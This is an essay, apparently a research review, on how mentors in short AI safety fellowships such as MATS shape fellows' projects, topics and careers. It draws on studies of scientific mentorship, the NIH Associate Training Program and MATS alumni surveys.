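Applicants who know that reviewers score publications would still have good reason to want some. In May 2026, MATS recommended that reviewers keep assessing publication record, which it called the "most consistent signal across cohorts", though the evidence for this is limited. Central reviewers' scores for publication record were available for only two of the cohorts, 8.0 and 9.0. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the score contributed more than any other feature to predicting which of those fellows would later publish, but past papers are an obvious predictor of future ones, and only 23 of the 108 fellows had published. MATS also found that no feature of an application strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts it examined.

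Papers also take time to appear. About six months after cohort 9.0, MATS's tracker listed publications for 12 of its 87 fellows, compared with 26 of 42 for cohort 6.0 after about two years. Many fellows therefore probably apply for their next position before their fellowship paper is out, and a slow or uncertain project puts them at a further disadvantage. Risky projects may also hurt their grant applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that peer review penalizes risk-taking more for novice investigators and in more novel areas of research, and many AI safety fellows are new researchers in a new field.

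### The case for starting small

A fellow can follow Nanda's advice to begin with a small extension of existing work, where feedback comes quickly, and still take risks. They could spend 10 of the 12 weeks testing five ideas for two weeks each. If each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 83%, the same as for the doctoral student with five years. A failed idea takes up only two weeks, so a fellow can try ideas that will probably fail. Small projects can't replace research that needs months of work before anyone knows whether it is promising.

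Trying several ideas may also build the judgment needed for larger bets, because a researcher who picks a single large problem waits a long time to learn whether it was a good choice. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama studied how scientists divided their time during early-career training. Spending more time preparing a topic, which includes settling the research question, led to more novel work, while spending more time producing results led to less novel work. The effects lasted for over 10 years after the scientists had switched topics. They think that trial and error in choosing topics teaches creative skills that are useful in any field.

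Their result is about novelty, not risk, and it supports only some small projects. A fellow who receives a finished research question and spends 12 weeks running experiments gets very little of this practice. GovAI's two weeks of exploration and LASR's week of criticising proposals offer more.

A mentor can also reduce a project's risk without making it less ambitious. Franzoni and Stephan describe scientists who use money from an old grant to get the first results for their next proposal. A mentor could run a quick test of an idea before pitching it to fellows. Having a second use for the work also helps. The team behind IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, first put their instruments in ice that was too shallow and full of bubbles. They then realised that they had built an extremely sensitive detector of exploding stars. A fellow has no time to wait for that kind of luck,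 but can ask at the start what the code or data could be used for if the main idea failed.

Stipends remove some of the pressure to choose safe projects, because fellows don't need quick results to pay their rent. For winter 2023–24, MATS and its funding partner set the stipend at $4,800 a month, which would have satisfied 85% of the former fellows MATS surveyed, including the 35% who would have taken part for nothing. Some of those who would have accepted little or no money had savings or a job to return to, so a failed project would harm them less than someone with neither.

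The stipend ends with the programme, though, and Rocket and colleagues found that fellows saw funding as a bigger obstacle at the end of that winter's programme than at the start. An extension would give a risky project more time to succeed. But MATS decides on extensions after seeing fellows' work, so a fellow can't count on one when choosing a project.

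## Does following or leaving the mentor's topic lead to greater impact?

A mentee who stays on the mentor's topic can reuse the mentor's methods and data, and usually has something to publish sooner. Two large studies of scientists' careers seem to conflict on whether staying also leads to more important work. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) found that mentees succeeded most when they broke away from their mentor's topics. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* (Waverly Ding, Christopher Liu, Andy Back and Beril Yalcinkaya) found that new faculty members who stayed closer to their mentor's research won more grants, published more and were cited more.

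The results conflict less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues studied grants and output in the first ten years of an independent career. Ma and colleagues studied prizes and other honours, and compared mentees who already had similar citation records.

### The students of future prizewinners

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether great mentors improve their students or merely attract great ones. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and mentees who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017, but their regressions use only 18,265 observations. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had equally good records but never won one.

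The match covered 11 measures: discipline, gender, year of first publication, university rank, topic expertise, numbers of papers, citations, students and coauthors, average journal impact factor, and h-index (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). It covered the period from the mentors' first papers to the year of the prize. A student choosing between two such mentors could hardly have told from their records which one would win, so both should have attracted similar students. If the future winner's students then did better, the likely reason is something the mentor taught them.

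The two groups of students looked similar when they graduated. They got first jobs at universities of nearly identical rank, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. In Chemistry World, Roberta Sinatra, who uses large datasets to study social systems at the IT University of Copenhagen, praised the study's controls. But as with any matching, some selection effects may remain.

The future prizewinners' students went on to be far more successful:

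| Outcome for the mentee | Raw ratio | Regression estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Became a "superstar" | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

A superstar is someone who has won a prize, belongs to the academy and is in the top 25% of their field by citations. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report, and the last two estimates are only just statistically significant.

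The regression estimates are much smaller than the raw ratios because they hold constant other factors, including the mentee's citations and number of coauthors. But if a mentor teaches students to write better papers, and better papers get more citations, holding citations constant removes part of the mentor's effect. The true effect could be larger than the regression estimates, or smaller if hidden selection remains.

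For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students published less than the other group and received fewer citations, averaging 28 a year compared with 37, before overtaking them. Ma and colleagues consider their main result conservative because an early lead usually grows. The slow start also makes it less likely that the future prizewinners simply had better students.

It is unclear why the students started slowly. Future prizewinners may have given them harder problems that took longer to produce results. The prize itself may also have contributed to their later success by drawing attention to the winner's former students. Ma and colleagues checked for this by looking only at students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, and the ratios hardly changed (5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the academy). These students had time to build their own records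 before their mentor became famous, but the mentor could still have nominated them for honours afterwards.

### Topics and joint papers

Ma and colleagues used the same regressions to study independence. Mentees were more likely to achieve all three kinds of success if their topics differed more from their mentor's, and less likely if they wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor.

According to the paper's text, going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5. That multiplies the odds by about 0.22, so odds of 1 to 20 would fall to about 1 to 90. The paper's regression table gives a larger drop, between 2.8 and 3.1, which would multiply the odds by about 0.05 to 0.06. Few people are at either extreme, though. Going from 10% joint papers to 40% would cut the odds by about a third, using the 1.5 figure.

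The share of papers written with the supervisor is a problematic measure because it depends partly on career length. Suppose two mentees each write five papers with their supervisor. One then stops publishing, so her share is 100%. The other writes 95 more papers without the supervisor, so his share is 5%, and he is much more likely to win a prize. Writing with the supervisor didn't harm the first mentee's chances; her share is high because her career was short. The regressions partly allow for this through citations and number of coauthors, but they don't control for career length.

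A mentee can also stop writing papers with a mentor but still work with the mentor's former collaborators. Xing and colleagues found that working with these collaborators was associated with higher impact, and that mentees whose research was moderately distant from their mentor's had the most citations.

### The benefits of staying close

Ding and colleagues studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained with 5,632 mentors at US research universities between 1985 and 2009 and later became faculty members. Scientists whose research overlapped more with their mentor's were more likely to win an R01, the main NIH grant for an independent researcher's project. They also tended to win more R01s and more grant money, publish more papers and more top-cited papers, and receive more citations.

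They considered four ways that overlap with the mentor's topic could affect a mentee's career. A mentee who stays close to the topic can use more of the tacit knowledge gained in the mentor's lab, such as which results to distrust. The mentee may also benefit from the mentor's status, because reviewers trust someone who continues a respected line of work. But reviewers may doubt that the ideas are the mentee's own, and the mentee may have to compete with the mentor, who usually has more money and a bigger lab.

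The consistently positive results suggest that the two benefits outweigh the two costs. To find out which benefit mattered more, Ding and colleagues compared fields of different maturity and mentors of different status. If status mattered more, overlap should help most when the mentor is famous, whereas if tacit knowledge mattered more, overlap should probably help most in young fields, where less of the necessary knowledge is in print. According to a summary from the University of Hong Kong's business school, where Back works, the results fit tacit knowledge better.

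What appears to be an earlier version of the paper examines status in more detail. It compares *academic siblings*, scientists who had the same mentor, and uses the dates on which mentors won major awards, because an award suddenly raises a mentor's status without changing what earlier mentees learned in the laboratory. In both tests, overlap helped less as mentors became more prominent, the opposite of what we would expect if status were the main reason it helped.

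This is good evidence against the status explanation, but it doesn't measure tacit knowledge directly. A successful mentor is likely to work in a well-funded area, and a mentee who stays there can apply for the same money. Comparing siblings doesn't rule out funding as an explanation, because the sibling who moves away may also move to an area with fewer grants.

Ding and colleagues also found no relationship between overlap and how *disruptive* the mentees' early work was. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. By this measure, staying close to the mentor didn't seem to make mentees' research less original.

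The evidence on citations is less secure than the evidence on grants. What appears to be an earlier version of the study, which covered more people (15,271) and a longer period, described the evidence on scientific impact as weak.

### Honours, grants and citations

Ma and colleagues found that, among mentees with similar citation records, those who worked further from their mentor's topics won more honours. Because their regressions hold citations constant, this result doesn't show that moving away brings more citations. Ding and colleagues found that mentees who stayed closer were cited more, which is compatible with the first finding.

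Suppose two chemists have the same number of citations, but one works on her former supervisor's subject and the other has a subject of his own. A prize committee might credit much of her work to the supervisor, who started it, while it is more likely to credit the other chemist for his. If topic difference runs from 0 to 1, as such scales usually do, the regression implies that a mentee whose topic is 0.2 further from the mentor's has about 45% higher odds of winning a prize. But if moving away reduces citations enough, the mentee could still have a lower chance of a prize overall.

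Ma and colleagues write that mentees "do their best work" when they break from their mentor's topics, but their regressions support a narrower claim about who gets honours. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that it was up to the mentee to use the mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground.

Both research teams think tacit knowledge explains their results, but they disagree about where it is most useful. Ding and colleagues think it gives mentees an advantage when they stay near the mentor's subject. Ma and colleagues see it as general skills, such as choosing problems and presenting results, that mentees can take to a new subject. Tacit knowledge probably includes both skills that are of little use in another field, such as keeping a particular cell culture alive, and skills that are useful almost everywhere, such as recognizing when a result is too good to be true. Neither study measured the two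 kinds separately.

Grants and prizes also reward different things. Grant reviewers judge whether the applicant can carry out the project, and experience with the mentor's methods helps convince them. A prize committee judges who was responsible for a past advance. This can explain why staying close to the mentor's topic helps with grants even if it hurts with prizes, but not why Ding and colleagues also found more papers and citations among those who stayed close.

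### Early and late outcomes

The ten-year reversal that Ma and colleagues found is between students of future prizewinners and students of other mentors. They don't report how mentees who left their mentor's topic compared with those who stayed at each career stage, so the reversal isn't direct evidence that following the mentor's topic leads to greater impact early in a career and leaving it leads to greater impact later.

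The study by Xing and colleagues is better evidence, because it followed topics over time and found that the mentor's central ones came to have less impact than others only after a decade or more. This pattern holds only among scientists who kept publishing.

The two ten-year periods also start at different times. Ma and colleagues counted from graduation, while Ding and colleagues counted from the start of a faculty job, which in biomedicine usually follows several years as a postdoc. With a four-year postdoc, Ding and colleagues' period would run from year 4 to year 14 after the PhD, including about four years after the future prizewinners' students took the lead. If leaving the mentor's topic paid off at about the same time, some of the benefit should have appeared in those four years. It may have been too small to outweigh the results from earlier years, or it may come later. It would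 help to extend Ding and colleagues' analysis to 20 or 30 years and break the results down by year.

### Who is in the sample

Everyone in Ding and colleagues' sample had become a faculty member. If leaving the mentor's topic makes it harder to get a faculty job, the people who left and still got one may be unusually good.

Suppose 100 trainees stay close to their mentor's topic and 100 move away, and half of each group are exceptional. Every exceptional trainee gets a faculty job. Among the rest, half of those who stay close get one, but only a fifth of those who move away do.

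| | Exceptional, with a job | Others with a job | Exceptional share of new faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed close | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Moved away | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A study of faculty alone would find that those who moved away did better, even if moving away helped nobody. Ding and colleagues found the opposite, so sampling only faculty doesn't easily explain their result. If anything, this bias may have led them to underestimate the benefit of staying close.

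The same bias could help explain why Ma and colleagues found the opposite, since their sample consists mostly of people at research institutions. But the bias is probably small, because in Woo and Shibayama's dissertation data, which weren't limited to future faculty, students who moved away from their supervisor's topic were only slightly more likely to stop publishing. They also found that supervisors who allowed more distant topics trained just as many future supervisors on average, though they trained more in fast-changing fields and fewer in slow ones.

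The mentors in the two studies also differed. Ma and colleagues compared future prizewinners with people who had equally strong records, so nearly all the mentors in their study were prominent. What appears to be an earlier version of Ding and colleagues' work reports that overlap helps less when the mentor has high status. If that is right, overlap should have helped least among mentors like these. This could explain a smaller benefit, but an actual disadvantage would also require some harm from working on the same topic as a famous mentor, such as losing credit to them.

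The studies also measured overlap differently, which might matter. Mentees can write few papers with their mentor and still work on the same subject, or write many together on a subject the mentee brought. If a moderate distance is best, as Xing and colleagues found, moving closer would help mentees who are very far from their mentor, and moving away would help those who are very near. A study could therefore find either result, depending on where most of its scientists started.

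No one has tested these explanations against each other in a single dataset. The most convincing explanation is that the regressions by Ma and colleagues hold citations constant, because it requires no further assumption about how careers work. Differences in mentors' status are the next most convincing, since there is some direct evidence for them. Timing may well matter, but there is less evidence for it than the ten-year reversal suggests.

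### Learning from two different mentors

Ma and colleagues took most of their mentor–student links from doctoral theses. A scientist who leaves the thesis supervisor's topic could therefore be choosing a topic independently or following a second mentor.

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had both a PhD supervisor and a postdoctoral mentor (*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, 2018). The 18,856 "researchers" in the abstract are combinations of a trainee and two mentors, covering 12,853 different trainees. A trainee counted as successful if they later trained at least one graduate student or postdoc. About 60% didn't, including some who may have had excellent careers in industry.

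Liénard and colleagues measured similarity by turning the abstracts of each person's papers into a list of 400 numbers and comparing the lists. Trainees were more likely to succeed if their two mentors had worked on dissimilar subjects and if their own work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. Including similarity to the PhD supervisor did not improve the final statistical model, which covered the 2,109 combinations with enough data. Liénard and colleagues conclude that successful trainees combine the expertise of two different mentors.

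If so, leaving one mentor's topic and following another's could be part of the same strategy. A student who moves from a physicist's laboratory to a neuroscientist's might look independent to Ma and colleagues, because they would compare her only with the physicist, even though her new topic may come largely from the neuroscientist.

The mentors' records of training people predicted a trainee's success better than similarity did. A trainee's odds of success were 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

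In the *Reviewers' Comments*, which the journal published, two of the three reviewers questioned the main conclusion. One asked why anyone should trust the similarity measure, and suspected that comparing words rather than topics made it very noisy. The same reviewer warned that everyone should be "extra careful" because the finding agreed so well with intuition. Liénard and colleagues replied that an earlier paper had validated the method, and that reducing the words to 400 numbers works much like sorting papers into topics. In the published paper, they report a correlation of 0.70 between their measure and keyword overlap for 450,000 pairs of authors. That is reasonable agreement, but the two measures would still often rank pairs differently.

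Another reviewer suggested that trainees might succeed because they moved to a thriving area, whether or not they combined anything. Liénard and colleagues checked whether being close to a mentor helped more when that mentor trained many people, and found that it didn't. They still accepted that the reviewer's explanation was likely true of some trainees and would be hard to separate from their own, since a successful postdoctoral mentor probably works in a thriving area.

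The measure has another problem. Liénard and colleagues left out joint papers to keep them from inflating the similarity between two people. But most of what someone publishes before the end of a postdoc is written with one of the two mentors, so removing the papers written with the postdoctoral mentor would leave mostly the trainee's PhD work. A high score could therefore mean that the trainee's PhD was already close to the new mentor's subject, rather than that the trainee learned a second field and combined it with the first.

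Combining two fields may also be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists with several PhD supervisors tended to be more successful. Those whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely either to train many students later or to train none. Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk, high-gain strategy because attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail.

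A neuroscientist or physicist who joins an AI safety fellowship after a PhD is in a similar position to these trainees, with the fellowship mentor as the second mentor. A recent graduate with no earlier research training has no such expertise to combine with what the mentor teaches. If they leave the mentor's topic early, they may just lose the only research expertise they have begun to acquire.

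### Judging mentors after two years or ten

A fellowship programme judging its mentors will usually look at what it can count soon, such as papers and jobs within two years. If a university had ranked the mentors that Ma and colleagues studied by their students' citations five years after graduation, it would probably have put the future prizewinners below their matched colleagues, because the prizewinners' students were getting about a quarter fewer citations in those years. After 15 or 20 years, the ranking would have been reversed.

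The size of a research group seems to have a similar effect. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* describes an analysis of 1.5 million scientists, in which trainees from large groups were 38% to 48% less likely to stay in academia than those from small groups. Those who did stay had more citations and were more often among the most-cited scientists. Which group size looks better may therefore depend on whether we count the trainees who stay or the ones who become highly cited. Selection could explain part of the citation difference, since the smaller share of large-group trainees who stay may have been better to begin with.

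Early measures of impact probably favour mentors whose fellows stay on the mentor's topic, since employers and funders can judge those fellows' work most easily. A mentor who encourages fellows to find their own problems might have fewer papers and jobs to show after two years, even if those fellows later do more important work. Nobody knows yet whether they will, because no MATS fellow is ten years past the programme.

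Each mentor has so few fellows that early publication counts also depend heavily on luck. In MATS's cohort 9.0, 14% of fellows had a listed publication after six months. If every fellow had that same chance, 64% of mentors with three fellows would have no fellow with a listed publication by then (0.86³).

Asking mentors which of their mentees did best isn't a safe alternative. Ma and colleagues mention an older study in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named people with careers almost identical to their own as their most successful mentees. Mentors' ratings could therefore have the same bias as early job placements, and a programme that used both might think that one confirmed the other.

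Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within the next few years could reasonably care more about what fellows produce soon than about who is influential in 2036. For that person, fellows' papers and jobs after two years are a more relevant measure, although they don't show whether the work made AI safer.

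## What a short fellowship can pass on

Most of the mentors in the studies so far had years to influence their mentees, while a fellowship mentor has a few months. A short programme can greatly change someone's career without passing on anything about how the mentor thinks.

Suppose a former fellow works at a safety organisation five years after her programme. The fellowship may have served as a *credential*, if the recruiter trusted the programme's name on her résumé. It may have given her a *network*, if a friend from her cohort told her about the job. Or it may have led to a *change of career*, if she was a web developer who would never otherwise have tried research. In all three cases, she might do research exactly as her colleagues do.

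*Imprinting* would mean that a former fellow still works the way she learned to in the fellowship, for example by distrusting a lie detector until it has caught unfamiliar kinds of lies. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) describes an imprint as something people pick up during a sensitive period, when they are unusually open to influence, and keep after their surroundings change. It cites earlier research suggesting that an imprint is more likely to show when people work with others who share it, have a lot of freedom in their work, and believe it has helped them succeed.

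A fellowship's credential should matter less once someone has a track record. Its network should affect whom fellows work with. A career change should affect which jobs they hold, but not how they work compared with others in the same job.

### Doctors who trained at the NIH

The Associate Training Program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is probably the closest historical comparison to a fellowship. During the Vietnam War, it let young doctors subject to the draft fulfil their military service by working under NIH researchers. Azoulay and colleagues studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975, all of whom had passed a first screen and interviewed on campus. Of these, 1,929 attended, and the other 1,146 form the comparison group. That group could be studied only because in 2015 an archivist found their index cards, which people had assumed were destroyed.

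About two-thirds of the participants stayed for exactly two years, and nearly all the rest stayed for three or more. Two years is more than eight times as long as the main phase of MATS. Many people in the comparison group also trained in research at ordinary academic hospitals, and their total training was only about six months shorter. The study therefore mostly compares training at the NIH with research training elsewhere, rather than with no research training.

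Azoulay and colleagues followed the applicants' careers until 2017, when the youngest was 65. They weighted the two groups to match on recorded characteristics such as earlier publications and medical school, much as Liu and colleagues did in their study of patenting.

| Outcome | Participants | Comparison group | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
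| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | +19 percentage points |
| Publications after training | 78 | 37 | +64% |
| Citations | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| Trainees who later won an R01 grant | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |

Participants' odds of choosing a research career rose by a factor of 2.17, which the paper's abstract describes as being twice as likely to choose one. In probability terms, a rise of 17 points from 46% would make participants about 1.4 times as likely to start in research, which is still a very large effect for a training programme.

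### Did their way of working last?

Azoulay and colleagues were particularly interested in *translational* research, which connects laboratory science with the treatment of patients. Two participants, Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, saw patients at the NIH with an inherited form of high cholesterol. Later, in the laboratory, they traced the disease to missing receptors, which helped lead to statins and won them a Nobel Prize.

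The researchers measured style by the subject terms that indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach to papers. A paper with a laboratory term but no disease term counted as basic science, one with both as translational, and one with only a disease term as "other clinical". Clinical trials had their own category. Authors don't choose these terms, so they can't make their work look translational by giving it a fashionable label.

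The table shows how many more papers of each kind participants published than the comparison group, after weighting. It covers only people who published in the relevant period.

| Type of paper | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +43% | +48% |
| Basic science | +156% | +120% |
| Translational | +67% | +54% |
| Clinical trials | +65% | +54% |
| Other clinical | −10% (not significant) | +12% (not significant) |

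The pattern during training is similar to the pattern in the decades afterwards, as we would expect from imprinting. But the "translational" label fits the results less well than the abstract suggests. Translational papers rose by 54% and papers of all kinds by 48%, so the translational share of participants' work grew only slightly. Basic science papers rose far more. Participants did publish about twice as many papers in six journals known for translational research, which supports the label, but the clearer result is a lasting shift towards laboratory research.

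Career changes could explain some of that move. Participants were more likely to become professional researchers, who presumably spend more time in laboratories than doctors who publish occasionally. Azoulay and colleagues also weighted for the chance of leaving research, but they could only use characteristics recorded before the programme.

The programme's value as a credential is a less convincing explanation, because its effect on publications stayed roughly constant throughout participants' careers, long after employers could judge them by their own work. The evidence on networks is mixed. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers thought a strong network probably helped. But participants later wrote about 12% of their papers with peers from their training, compared with 13% in the comparison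 group. Those figures don't capture other kinds of help, such as recommending a friend for a job.

### What the interviewers might have seen

NIH interviewers tended to choose stronger applicants. Participants had published an average of 1.0 papers before applying, versus 0.6 for the comparison group, and 38% belonged to a medical honour society, versus 26%. Adjusting for recorded differences like these shrank the effects by a quarter to a half, so differences that only the interviewers saw could account for some of what remains.

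Azoulay and colleagues calculated that that hidden selection would have to be at least 1.5 times as strong as selection on the recorded characteristics to explain away the effects on publications, citations and grants. The effect on publications was also at least as large among applicants who had never published, whose potential was harder to judge.

Recollections from the time suggest the interviews were rather haphazard. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his education in literature had helped him more in his than his interest in the laboratory's subject. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

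Azoulay and colleagues also argue that selection can't easily explain the difference in style, because interviewers could hardly have recognised an aptitude for translational research in particular. That seems right, but interest is much easier to recognise. An applicant who said he loved laboratory work might have been more likely both to get in and to do it for the rest of his life.

People who stayed for three years published 106% more than the comparison group, while those who stayed for two published 49% more. But who stayed for a third year wasn't random, because by then supervisors knew who was promising.

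Only 12 participants spent a year or less in the programme, and they are the closest match to fellows in length of stay. They published about 12% more than the comparison group, but with so few people, the true effect could be anything from roughly half as many papers to more than twice as many. They had also chosen to leave. The study provides good evidence that two years can have a lasting effect, but almost none about what three months can do.

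### Differences from a fellowship today

The draft gave many capable doctors a reason to apply to the NIH even if they had never planned to do research, so the NIH could change many careers. Most AI safety fellows are already trying to enter the field. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows in winter 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. The programme may have helped these people, but it didn't have to persuade them to try research.

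For many of the doctors, the NIH was also their first serious experience of research, and about 60% had no publications when they applied. Azoulay and colleagues think this timing mattered. Fellows vary more in research experience. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% had a PhD or were studying for one, so another supervisor may already have shaped their general research habits, though they may still have been very open to influence on questions specific to AI safety.

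Doctors who left the NIH could take established research jobs. American medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005, and former participants filled many of the posts. They were therefore free to apply their training and had colleagues who shared it, two of the conditions under which the imprint of training tends to show. A former fellow who joins an organisation full of other fellows may have similar advantages, while one who works alone has the same freedom but lacks colleagues with that training.

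The study also suggests that a programme matters less when people can get similar training elsewhere. The increase in publications was 103% for those who applied between 1965 and 1969, 77% for 1970 to 1972, and a statistically insignificant 15% for 1973 to 1975. The first figure rests on a comparison group of only 78 people. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the decline reflects the spread of good research training beyond the NIH. Someone MATS rejects today can apply to Astra, SPAR or LASR Labs, so each programme may add little on its own even if fellowships as a whole add a lot.

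### Where fellows go afterwards

In 2025, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that share the programme caused. For example, if 60% of similar applicants who didn't get in also ended up in the field, the programme would have added 20 percentage points.

An earlier survey shows how much such a figure can depend on who replies. In 2024, MATS received replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which makes 78% together. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer a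 survey about it, so the true share may well be below 78%.

People who had recently finished an extension were less settled. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. A third were independent researchers, and 17% hadn't found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people, so one more job offer could have changed a figure by almost 6 points.

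The most recent of these surveys, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, but its employment figures are hard to use. Adding up its results by cohort gives 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. Those categories may overlap, since some labs have large safety teams, but that would not explain why MATS also summarises the first figure as "50–80%+".

### What fellows credit

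The same 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them:

| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS's own summary puts connections and the résumé ahead of skill, but skill comes first in the table. The résumé, connections and references have 75 mentions between them, but these were three options against one for skill, and the same person may have named more than one. Skill also came first in the 2024 survey. Of the alumni who described how MATS had helped them get through a hiring process, 49% named skill and 38% named credentials that employers could recognise.

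Fellows attribute much of a programme's value to their mentors. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that 61% of fellows credited their mentor with at least half the programme's value. The following winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part. Alumni in the 2024 survey rated their peers slightly higher than their mentors, with 82% saying that peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

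One alum in that survey thought the best thing about MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. Another also valued getting a better picture of the field, but found it hard to say whom it came from, since seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties had all contributed. If the second alum's experience is typical, much of what fellows absorb comes from the community rather than from their own mentor. Comparing two mentors in the same programme would miss most of that influence, because their fellows share the same community.

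In the summer 2023 survey, fellows who gave their mentor less of the credit were more likely to report getting better at developing a *theory of change*, an account of how their research would reduce the risks from AI. This is only a correlation between answers from at most 60 people, but it suggests that fellows may learn why a problem matters partly from people other than their mentor.

### Hours with a mentor

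Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentor spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. At the median rate, a fellow in a 12-week programme would get 24 hours of the mentor's time, or 5% of a 480-hour fellowship. That is twice the minimum MATS sets, but about a tenth of what a doctoral student gets from an hour a week with a supervisor over five years.

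Mentoring varied a lot between fellows. One fellow described weekly meetings of 20 to 30 minutes near the end, mostly spent giving updates, while another had a mentor who read their updates every day and sent ideas several times a week. In the 2024 survey, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

About half the fellows in summer 2023 said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of their project, and the other half had mentors who were more involved in the implementation. A mentor who never looks at the code or raw data can still give good advice about direction, but has little chance to pass on the tacit habits that Collins saw laser builders pick up from each other.

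### Gains in research taste

MATS has also asked fellows to rate themselves from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the programme. In winter 2023–24, the average rating rose by 1.93 points for knowledge of the field's agendas, 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for theory of change. So fellows thought they had improved slightly more in knowledge and skill than in research taste and theory of change, which are both kinds of judgment.

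On the taste scale, a 5 meant a fellow could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions by themselves. A gain of 1.35 is a little less than half that distance, which would be a lot for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate.

There are good reasons to doubt that they were. Fellows couldn't see their earlier answers, and some ratings fell, perhaps because fellows had discovered how much they didn't know. Ratings may also rise only because fellows feel more confident. Someone who spent the same ten weeks doing research without a mentor might also have improved.

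The question also covered only part of taste, namely how well fellows could adjust a project's direction, including whether they noticed confusion and gave up on unproductive approaches. A fellow could improve at all of that while working on a problem the mentor had chosen.

Good work during a fellowship doesn't show that the fellow has acquired research taste. One fellow in summer 2023 thought they would have worked on "far less promising stuff" without their mentor's research taste. The mentor's guidance helped, but the fellow may have relied on it without learning to judge alone which work is promising.

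### Comparing fellows with near misses

None of these surveys shows what would have happened without the fellowship. The NIH study suggests that one way to find out is to follow the people who almost got in, but no such study seems to have been published for any AI safety fellowship.

MATS could compare the applicants who stayed on its waiting list with the fellows ranked just above them. Including the top fellows would make the comparison less fair, since they would probably have done well anyway. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the waiting list. If 60 fellows were close enough to the cutoff, and 60% of the waitlisted applicants were working in AI safety two years later, one cohort would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points between the groups. Two cohorts would give the same chance of detecting a difference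 of about 16 points, which is enough to detect an effect as large as the NIH's 17-point effect on first jobs.

Many rejected applicants apply again, though. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some people on the waiting list will get into a later cohort, and others will join a different programme. The study should keep them in their original group, but it would then measure the effect of getting in at the first attempt, which is probably smaller than the effect of doing a fellowship compared with doing none.

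An online comment, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, suggests a long-term comparison of different training programmes instead. That would help describe what their alumni do, but SPAR and MATS admit very different people, so it would be much less useful for showing what either programme had taught them.

### What fits into three months

A mentor can pass on a topic in almost no time. Fellows typically work out a project with their mentor in the early weeks, and can start learning its methods and literature before they are convinced it is important. They may not stay on the topic, however.

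Three months also seems long enough for a mentor to write a useful reference. After 24 hours of discussing one project, a mentor can describe how a fellow reacts to a failed experiment or an objection, which an employer would struggle to learn from an interview. The reference is useful straight away, even if the fellow hasn't changed.

A short fellowship could plausibly pass on working habits too, because fellows practise them so often. Someone who runs dozens of experiments has dozens of chances to check a surprising result or look for the quickest way to disprove an idea. Fellows in summer 2023 said they had learned to run experiments faster, to be more sceptical of their own hypotheses, and to apply the standards of proof used in interpretability. If a three-month fellowship leaves an imprint, it is probably a habit of this kind. To test this, someone would have to check whether former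 fellows still had the habit years later, under a different manager.

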